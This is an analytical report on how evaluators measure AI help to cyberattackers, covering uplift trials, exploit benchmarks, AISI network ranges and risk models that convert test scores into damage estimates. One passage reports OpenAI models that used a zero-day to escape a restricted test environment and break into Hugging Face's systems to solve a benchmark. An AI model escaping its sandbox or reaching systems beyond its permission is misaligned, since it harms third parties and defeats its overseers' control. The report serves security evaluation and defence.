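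Trial participants rarely resemble the attackers who worry policymakers. Researchers can't enrol criminals, so they study students, employees or professionals, who have different motives and much less at stake. Paying participants for success would make them try harder, but it would also give the control group more reason to cheat. One interviewee recommended using staged product releases as natural experiments, because some customers get a new model before others for reasons unrelated to their skill. This could work well for measuring productivity, but studying attacks this way would require knowing which intruders had used which model, and investigators often don't. RAND's proposed shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity would make such comparisons more feasible.

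Of the 16 studies that interviewees discussed, nine had been published, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Public evidence may make AI look less helpful to attackers than it is, because a trial that found a dangerous effect would be the most sensitive to release. This would be the opposite of the bias in most fields, where researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. The proposed remedy is tiered access, in which trusted reviewers see the full details and everyone else sees enough to interpret the result. An advisory board of outside experts would help decide what belongs in each tier. The board would need to be independent, since a company might otherwise cite security to hide a result that was merely embarrassing.

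The interviewees raised five other difficulties:

| Difficulty | Why it matters in a hacking trial | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A trial covers only a few of the routes an attacker could take | Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others | Build shared libraries of tasks, and ask experts in advance how realistic each task is |
| "Without AI" has no fixed meaning | Uplift looks larger against a bare search engine than against software that already includes AI | Agree on standard control conditions, and state which tools the model replaces |
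| People differ in their skill with AI | A participant may gain little for want of practice with chatbots | Test this skill beforehand, offer training and randomise within each skill level |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Those without it may give up sooner | Conceal the groups from the people who mark and analyse the results |
| Results date quickly | The next model may be much better, and users more practised | Document the conditions fully, so that others can judge what still applies |

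The choice of control matters more as AI improves. If each new model adds 8 points to novices' success and a company compares it only with the previous model, every release looks like a modest step, even though novices gain 40 points over five releases. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Companies could avoid it by always including the same comparison group, such as people with only a search engine, even when that is no longer realistic.

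Better documentation won't make an old result current, but researchers can update one without recruiting participants again. RAND's re-test gave old challenges to new agents. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) revisited transcripts from a biology trial and found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the models participants had used. Both methods are quick ways to identify null results that no longer deserve much confidence, but they don't measure how people would have used the better help.

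Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs, since no single trial can avoid all these problems. This is sound advice as long as the studies have different weaknesses. Five small trials of chatbots with student volunteers would produce similar results, but those results could all be wrong about what a professional can do with an AI agent.

### Counting steps as well as finishers

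Researchers can also learn more from the participants they already have by measuring success on each sub-task, as several interviewees recommended. A yes-or-no outcome is the same for someone who gives up after ten minutes and someone who fails at the final step, so it leaves out most of what happened in eight hours.

The statistical advantage can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack chain has eight checkpoints, and that novices reach 3 on average without AI and 4.5 with it. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, a trial with 40 people per group would measure the gain of 1.5 checkpoints to within about 1.1. It would have roughly a three-in-four chance of a significant result, compared with an even chance in the earlier example, which counted finishers.

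Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift researchers should stop relying on significance tests because people and circumstances vary too much. They say trials should instead describe in detail what happened, including the number and kind of mistakes people made at each stage. This would help a developer find where AI makes the difference. But a company deciding whether to release a model still needs to know whether a gain could be due to chance, so the description should include confidence intervals.

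Measuring more points also makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive across eight separate tests at the usual significance threshold could be as high as a third. Researchers can control this by naming one main measure before the trial begins and treating the others as clues about where the difference arose.

Later checkpoints are also hard to compare fairly. If AI helps weak participants through the opening, the people who reach the middle with AI will be less able on average than those who reach it without AI. They may then do worse there, making AI seem useless or harmful at a step where it helps. The segmented design that Romero-Severson and colleagues propose avoids this by letting everyone attempt every segment, so each comparison includes all the participants. It is less realistic, though, because a real intruder who fails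 at the start never reaches the middle.

Some checkpoints matter more than others. Aguirre and colleagues advise concentrating measurement on bottlenecks, the steps where a little extra help would quickly lead to more successful attacks. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the largest practical difference appeared only when they counted who had reached the internal network. They would have found no uplift if they had measured only whether people got into the network, because everyone did. Total points would have ranked the agent working alone above the average person using it, although the agent never left the outer machines.

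## Models that attack without a human operator

Tests of models working alone need no volunteers, so evaluators can usually run them many more times than the single run by Yu and colleagues. These tests measure capability, but they also give an idea of a novice's uplift once a model can complete an attack from a one-sentence goal. Whether models can do this yet depends on how much of an attack the test covers.

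### From a crash to a working exploit

Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has only an input that makes it crash. An attacker has to turn that crash into control of the program, typically by finding a way to read and change its memory and then using that access to run their own code. CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, mainly tests whether a model can produce the crash. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), CyberGym's designers were planning a test of exploitation when they met a German group that had already started a prototype, and the two teams began working together.

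*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 898 flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch that fixed it. It then has two hours to run unauthorised code on a separate target. To prove that it has done so, it must retrieve hidden text that it could not otherwise reach. Two AI judges read the record of the attempt and decide whether the agent used the intended flaw. On 58 attempts that people had also labelled, one judge agreed with the human label every time and the other 56 times.

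In the main runs, the researchers switched off standard defences. One places a program at random positions in memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Another, V8's sandbox, limits the damage that a flaw in the engine can do. The researchers then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Still working, defences on | Hidden text retrieved through any flaw, defences off |
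|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The defences stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. The middle column is therefore a better indication of how the models would perform against a properly configured machine. By that measure, only two of the seven had much success.

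The last column may be more relevant to an attacker, who doesn't care which flaw lets them in. In 69 of its 226 successful retrievals, Mythos Preview used a flaw other than the intended one. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally a model abandoned the assigned flaw as unworkable and searched for another. The models may have recalled some of these other flaws from training data rather than discovered them, because the software versions are old.

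Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or about 17%, but nobody knows how many of the 898 can be exploited. Across all the runs, including some that lasted six hours, models exploited 239 of them. Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable flaws is therefore between 17% and 66%, depending on how many of the other 659 can be exploited. Each model also had only one attempt at each flaw, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, so the comparison that puts it ahead of GPT-5.5 isn't strictly fair.

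Models often failed because they gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable, and Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. An operator could prevent some of these failures by telling the model to keep going. Extra time alone did not help Opus 4.6, which stopped making progress after about half an hour. Mythos Preview was still solving new cases after two hours, and its total had not levelled off by the end of the six-hour runs.

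The runs were cheap compared with professional exploit development. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per flaw, including failed attempts, or roughly $260 per working exploit. OpenAI's safety filters were off for these runs. With the filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it ran any commands. That result may not hold for someone trying to disguise their purpose, who would probably write less ordinary prompts.

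*ExploitBench*, also from May 2026, measures how far a model gets before it fails. It breaks exploitation into 16 achievements, grouped into five levels:

| Level | What the model has to do | Achievements |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Make the program run the flawed code | 2 |
| Trigger | Make the flaw cause visible misbehaviour, such as a crash | 3 |
| Limited control | Read or change memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
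| Wider control | Find or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| Takeover | Redirect the program and run code of the attacker's choice | 2 |

Software checks every achievement. For example, it may place a random number somewhere in memory and ask the model's code to read it back. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, with all of the engine's normal defences on. Each is the kind of flaw for which Google has offered $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit.

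The eight publicly available models usually reached the flawed code and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 got any further. It got outside the sandbox on one flaw and needed OpenAI's own agent software to complete the takeover. Mythos Preview, which wasn't public, completed the takeover on 18 of the 41 flaws. A benchmark that counted only crashes would not have shown most of the difference between these models.

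Mythos Preview scored 18 out of 41 (44%) in *ExploitBench*, but in ExploitGym it exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws with the defences on (9%). The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with the model. *ExploitBench* supplies the patch, which reveals where the mistake was, and ExploitGym does not. ExploitGym also includes many crashes found by automatic testing tools, some of which may be harmless. The freight company's attacker would be closer to the *ExploitBench* case, because the server's maker has already published an update that anyone can compare with the old version.

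### A perfect score, and newer flaws

The results from May are already out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. Like the 18 out of 41, this score measures what the model can do with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face.

OpenAI doubted that the perfect score reflected skill alone. The benchmark's flaws had been public for months or years, so descriptions of them, or even working exploits, could have been in the model's training data. The company therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On these, Astra ran its own code much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computation. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, but a comparison with a weaker model doesn't establish how reliable Astra is. The set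 is also small, so each flaw accounts for five percentage points.

During the test on the newer set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. As in ExploitGym, the model was not limited to the flaw it had been given, so the benchmark is a worse measure of how well Astra exploits a particular flaw. But its use of the zero-days is more worrying than a high score would have been, because neither had a patch.

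Specialists also directed Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control. Because experts led these assessments, they show more clearly what a skilled operator can do with Astra than what Astra can do alone.

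### A network with a planted route

An exploit is one step in an attack chain. AISI, the British institute that commissioned RAND's trial, tests much more of the chain in "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with initial access to the network. AISI planted the flaws along the route, so a way through certainly exists. Nobody responds to the attack, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

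In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step hack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version of Mythos finished 3 of 10 runs and the newer version finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 runs.

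With only ten runs each, the gap between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test), so the figures don't show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. The difference also matters less for an attacker who can retry. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the company and spoil the next one.

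Open-weight models, which anyone can download, got less far. The best that AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. A full-length run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI can't tell whether models stall like this because they lack hacking skill or because they can't keep a long plan going. This matters for uplift because a person with no hacking skill might still help with the planning.

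AISI found that, across all its tests, leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The newer estimate predates the largest recent improvements in closed models, which open-weight developers may not match as quickly.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency and part of GCHQ, reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning the designers worked out how someone might attack it and planned the defences accordingly.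 They did not plant an attack route, so it was possible that no model would find one.

The institute published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The headline refers to the fastest run, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A typical run took almost three times as long. A proper comparison for the five hours would be the time skilled human attackers take on the same network. Some reports instead use the five months of building work, but as Thesis9's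 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares making a test with passing it.

Without human help, both Astra models went beyond applying known techniques. According to AISI, they treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen a model do this in its ranges before.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, that the true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. The result is much less informative about other networks, because all 23 successful runs attacked the same one. If its design contained a weakness that suited these models, they could succeed repeatedly here but do less well elsewhere. AISI would learn more from one run on each of twelve hardened networks than from another twelve runs on this one, but it understandably doesn't have twelve, since each would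 take five months to build.

A setup mistake also gave the models an advantage by letting them reach more of the internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other login details, but AISI treats the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the company. Zero Energy therefore tested how models move through a well-defended network, but provides little evidence about whether they could have entered from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

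AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies only to someone who has bypassed them, been approved to use a less restricted version, or stolen the model.

The models also had no internet access, which made the test harder because they couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompts. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network, since a larger network takes longer to explore but has more mistakes to exploit, and real employees can be tricked.

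The most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody was watching for an intruder or trying to stop one. The following calculation uses an invented figure to show how much this could matter. Suppose defenders have a probability *h* of noticing and stopping the attack in any given hour. The chance that an attack lasting *t* hours finishes undisturbed is:

P = (1 − h)^t

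If *h* is 5%, a run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would finish 45% of the time, instead of always. GPT-6 Astra's longer median run would finish only 11% of the time, and the fastest run would finish 76% of the time. A faster model would be harder to stop even if it were no better at hiding. But speed may also make an intruder easier to notice, as Hultquist suggested, in which case *h* would rise as *t* falls. Only a test with defenders can measure which effect is larger.

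### Real software

Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, has tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead of simulated products, with no planted flaws. The model gets an objective that evaluators can check and must work out how to reach it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

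| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty ratings didn't predict the models' results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Experts may misjudge which challenges are hard for a model, which would also be a problem for anyone who asked specialists to estimate a model's chances against a particular company. But both models failed every Elite challenge, which suggests that the highest rating does reflect difficulty.

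Astra's successes included finding new flaws in real products. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, although Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain the damage. Astra also found that, on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission to read text messages could change or delete them too.

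Irregular reports that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that Astra compromised a hardened browser and operating system. The most likely explanations are that OpenAI's experts were guiding Astra and that "hardened" meant different things in the two assessments. Irregular did its testing with OpenAI, so it had no obvious motive to understate the model's abilities. Until evaluators agree on a definition, a claim that a model can or cannot break into hardened systems means little without a description of those systems.

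Irregular's smaller, well-defined tasks show which skills improved:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Two of these tests are now saturated. Evasion scores did not improve, though they had plenty of room to. The suite has only 22 challenges, so it could have missed a small gain, but the result gives no evidence that models are improving as fast at hiding as at breaking in. This matters because moving through the network unnoticed was the hardest step in the freight company example.

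The UK government has tested models defensively on its own software. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study from the country's science ministry (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to search their published code for vulnerabilities. They recorded 407 findings, some of which would have let an intruder bypass a login, see private data or run commands on a government service. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which ordinary scanning software can't do. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

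The models' work cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This figure excludes the cost of the staff, who chose the code, built the tools around the models and decided which findings mattered. In one team, a chain of six AI agents checked each other's conclusions, and a person then went through every line, confirmed that the flaw was exposed and dealt with the false alarms. Other safeguards already covered some of the findings.

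The case study correctly argues that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. But the human work it describes went mostly into making sure the results were right, and an attacker doesn't need to be right as often. A government department has to check every warning before spending money on a repair, while a criminal can try all 407 and keep whichever ones work, at least against a victim who isn't watching. The amount of human checking in defensive work is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack would need.

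### What is left for the operator

One reading of these tests is that the operator's skill no longer matters, because the model needs only a goal. Without human help, the Astra models got through a network that specialists had tried to secure, and AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models at its highest level of cyber risk. RAND's re-test supports the same reading for simpler attacks. On this view, a novice would do as well as an expert, and an uplift trial would mostly measure whether participants were patient enough to let the model work without interfering.

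The opposing reading is right that people still have to get access, choose the target, keep the attack hidden and use what it yields. None of the tests measured a complete operation, and in each one at least one of these tasks was either done for the model or not tested. But the four tasks require very different amounts of hacking skill.

Getting into a network has usually required some expertise. The Last Ones and Zero Energy both started the model inside the network, and the agent that Yu and colleagues ran on its own never got past the outer machines. But the database flaw that Astra found would let an attacker in from outside wherever the server was reachable, and an operator can buy stolen passwords without knowing how to steal them. Access is still an obstacle at well-run companies, but an attacker doesn't have to be an expert to get past it.

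Choosing a target depends more on motive than on skill. The evaluators chose the target in every benchmark, but models have also broken into systems that nobody assigned them. In July 2026, according to Decipher, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards used a zero-day to escape a restricted test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to solve the benchmark. The journalist Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

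These incidents show that a model can select a victim as a means to its assigned goal, but not that it could identify a company worth robbing or would try to. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they pursue it.

Human expertise probably still matters most for staying hidden. It is the one skill in Irregular's tests that didn't improve, and no AISI range has measured it. An experienced intruder knows which actions security staff tend to notice and can tell an agent to avoid them or slow down, whereas a novice wouldn't know what to ask for. The difficulty of staying hidden protects only companies that have someone watching for intrusions, which many small companies don't.

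Using the result of an attack takes a different kind of judgement from hacking. An extortionist who can read a company's files and write a threatening letter may need no technical help. An intelligence service does need experts to use the result, for the same reasons that analysis is hard to automate, but it already employs them.

The second reading is therefore right that people still matter, but they don't necessarily need to be hackers. An operator with a capable, unrestricted model could probably attack a weakly defended company successfully with just a motive, some patience and a way into its network. Skill still matters when the company monitors its network, mainly for avoiding detection.

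Defenders of the second reading could also point out that attacks have not surged. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. But the most capable models had been available for only a couple of months, with restrictions, and criminals need time to adopt new tools, so a delay of that length fits either reading. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was already warning of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale.

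The NCSC gave its own assessment of Zero Energy on the day of AISI's results, in the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warns against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards, though such attacks would probably be detectable.

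This is a sensible middle position, but detection helps only if somebody acts on the alert, and in the fastest Zero Energy run they would have had about five hours. The NCSC tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, patch the rest within hours instead of days, and reconsider any risk assessment that dates from 2025 or earlier. It expects comparable capability to reach open-weight models during 2027. Users can often strip the safeguards from such models, so anyone with enough computing power to run one could then use it as AISI tested the Astra models, with nothing to stop it from helping an attacker.

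## Estimating real-world risk from test scores

A freight company can't use twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy to predict how many more attacks it will face. A trial with people could help, but it can only test AI models that already exist. In 2025, two groups tried to estimate real-world effects from test scores instead. Google DeepMind looked for the phases of an attack that take the most resources and tested an AI model on those. A team led by SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, built risk models that convert scores into expected damage in dollars.

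### Looking for the expensive steps

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's method. Google's threat analysts had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers used these, along with records of past break-ins, to choose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They divided each type into phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal.

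Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the phases that attackers struggle to get past. They considered how much time, labour and expertise each phase takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months. They argue that the main danger from AI is a sharp drop in the time, labour and expertise such phases require, because these demands have kept less skilled attackers out.

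Lower costs can lead to more attacks even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. In the freight company example, an attack had a 4% chance of success. If success brings in $100,000, the average attempt earns $4,000 before labour. If the labour costs $6,000, a sensible gang leaves the company alone. If a model cuts that to $2,000, the attack becomes worth trying. But this depends on which phase the model helps with. If writing the exploit accounts for $5,000 of the $6,000, the gang would still lose money even if the model made everything else free.

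DeepMind's researchers compare their approach to the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. They propose tracking the cost of a representative basket of attacks as models improve, and adding up the savings into a "cost differential score" for each model. This is a good idea, but the paper doesn't report such a score. It gives success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, but not how many hours or dollars a model would save anyone.

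### DeepMind's fifty challenges

DeepMind and outside organisations wrote 50 new capture-the-flag challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The model could run at most 30 commands in each. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 at least once and succeeded in 16% of 1,270 attempts.

| Skill | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
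| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The model solved eight of the ten easiest challenges and four of the 28 rated medium. Rodriguez and colleagues report that it solved none of the 12 hard ones, although their list of successes includes a hard challenge it solved 10% of the time. The model often got the details of a command wrong or kept trying small variations on a standard approach. They concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack or help much with a serious one.

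These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both Astra models have taken over a defended network without help. The limit of 30 commands would also rule out the long runs in which later models succeeded.

The high score for avoiding detection is surprising, because this is the skill that later improved least in Irregular's tests. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that their evasion tasks were easier for the model because they needed fewer steps. The model also often had information an intruder would lack. It searched a large set of files unnoticed in 50% of attempts when it could see how the detector worked, but in only 5% when it couldn't. The freight company wouldn't publish its detection rules, so the lower figure is a better guide to a real attack. The researchers were still right to test evasion, which most evaluations at the time left out.

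DeepMind's method helps defenders decide which phases to watch, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a risk assessment needs both estimates. Attackers will adopt a tool if it saves them money, requires less skill, or helps them reach more victims or avoid detection, and a test may measure an ability they don't want. They cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails wouldn't help these scammers.

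### Nine scenarios and one formula

Swanda later joined the SaferAI team, whose risk models include the number of attacks and the damage they cause. Murray and colleagues published nine of these models in December 2025. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs. Three of the others involve ransomware or the stolen passwords that make it possible, and two involve sabotage of power networks. For each scenario, the researchers estimate:

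Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They make the estimate three times: for attackers without useful AI, for attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and for attackers whose AI can solve every task in two benchmarks. The probability of success comes from multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps. The paper defines efficacy uplift as:

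Efficacy uplift = expected probability of attack success with AI ÷ expected probability of attack success at baseline

This is the ratio U from the uplift trials, except that it covers a whole attack and both probabilities are estimated, not measured. The baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, so the ratio measures the total effect of AI. That effect is larger than what a new model adds for a gang that already uses an older one.

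One of the two benchmarks, Cybench, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from human competitions. The fastest human team's recorded time on each, from a few minutes to more than a day, gives a rough measure of difficulty. The other, BountyBench, uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. It has no built-in measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check some of them.

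The risk models represent an AI model's ability by the hardest task it can solve, which can give a distorted picture. OpenAI's o3, the best performer on BountyBench that the researchers knew of, had found five of the vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of the 14 and three much harder tasks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that newer models were probably better than o3.

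### From a benchmark score to a ransomware bill

The paper's most detailed scenario is close to the freight company's. A gang of about ten people with resources of around $1 million looks for companies with 75 to 250 employees and a known flaw in their internet-facing software. It breaks in, steals files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

The researchers even had to estimate how many such gangs exist. They started with about 700 groups and individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted files, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. This gives about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

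They had three conflicting estimates of the number of attacks per year: about 150 based on the gang's working hours, 350 based on records of past attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the gang together. They chose 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

The next table shows the most likely value for each main quantity, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. Language models playing the part of experts produced the figures in the last two columns.

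| | Without useful AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
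| Moving through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.5m) |

Without AI, an attack has a 6.4% chance of success, after accounting for four other steps at which the gang rarely fails. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, which includes the recovery cost and an average ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing). Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore do about $102 million of damage a year.

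The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates for attackers with AI. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values together. It repeats this 100,000 times. One draw might have 12 gangs making 215 attempts each, with a 5% success rate and $0.9 million of damage per success, for a total of $116 million. Another might have 40 gangs, 500 attempts each, a 10% success rate and $1.2 million per success, for a total of $2.4 billion. A few draws in which every value is high pull the average far above the most common result.

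With the best AI of late 2025, the most likely total was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves both benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The baseline of $102 million and the later figure of $103 million with AI aren't comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, while the later figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. A fairer comparison multiplies the most likely values for the steps in all three cases. This gives a success rate of 6.4% without AI, about 11% with the AI of late 2025 and about 14% with AI that solves both benchmarks. The rates with AI are roughly 1.7 and 2.2 times the rate without it. These ratios are only a rough guide to efficacy uplift, which the paper calculates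 from the simulated averages.

No step in the table improves by more than 17 percentage points, but small gains at several steps multiply. Evaluators who look for a single bottleneck could miss this kind of uplift.

The ranges are very wide, partly because nobody knows how many gangs there are. That uncertainty affects the damage estimates both with and without AI, so it matters less for the ratio between them. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

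The researchers compared the baseline with real data. If all ransomware attackers earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the real total for 2024 at $813 million. This suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size, but it can't confirm the separate estimates, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total. The comparison also doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

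### What the experts had to guess

Estimates of what AI adds depend on a judgement that nobody has much experience making. An expert learns that a model can solve a particular puzzle and must estimate how much more often a criminal gang would then succeed at a particular step.

An earlier pilot shows how far experts must extrapolate from test scores to real-world risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a gang's chance of developing and deploying malware against a large American company, telling them to assume it was 25% without AI. For each of five Cybench challenges, the experts had 15 minutes to estimate the chance if the gang had help from a model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder. One challenge, "Unbreakable", requires getting past restrictions on what a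 small Python program will accept. In the paper's example, an expert raises their estimate of the gang's chance by 5% on learning that a model can solve this challenge.

On average, the experts thought that models available at the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining estimates still differed widely. Solving the puzzle shows that a model has some relevant skill, but none of the experts had watched a gang work with and without such a model.

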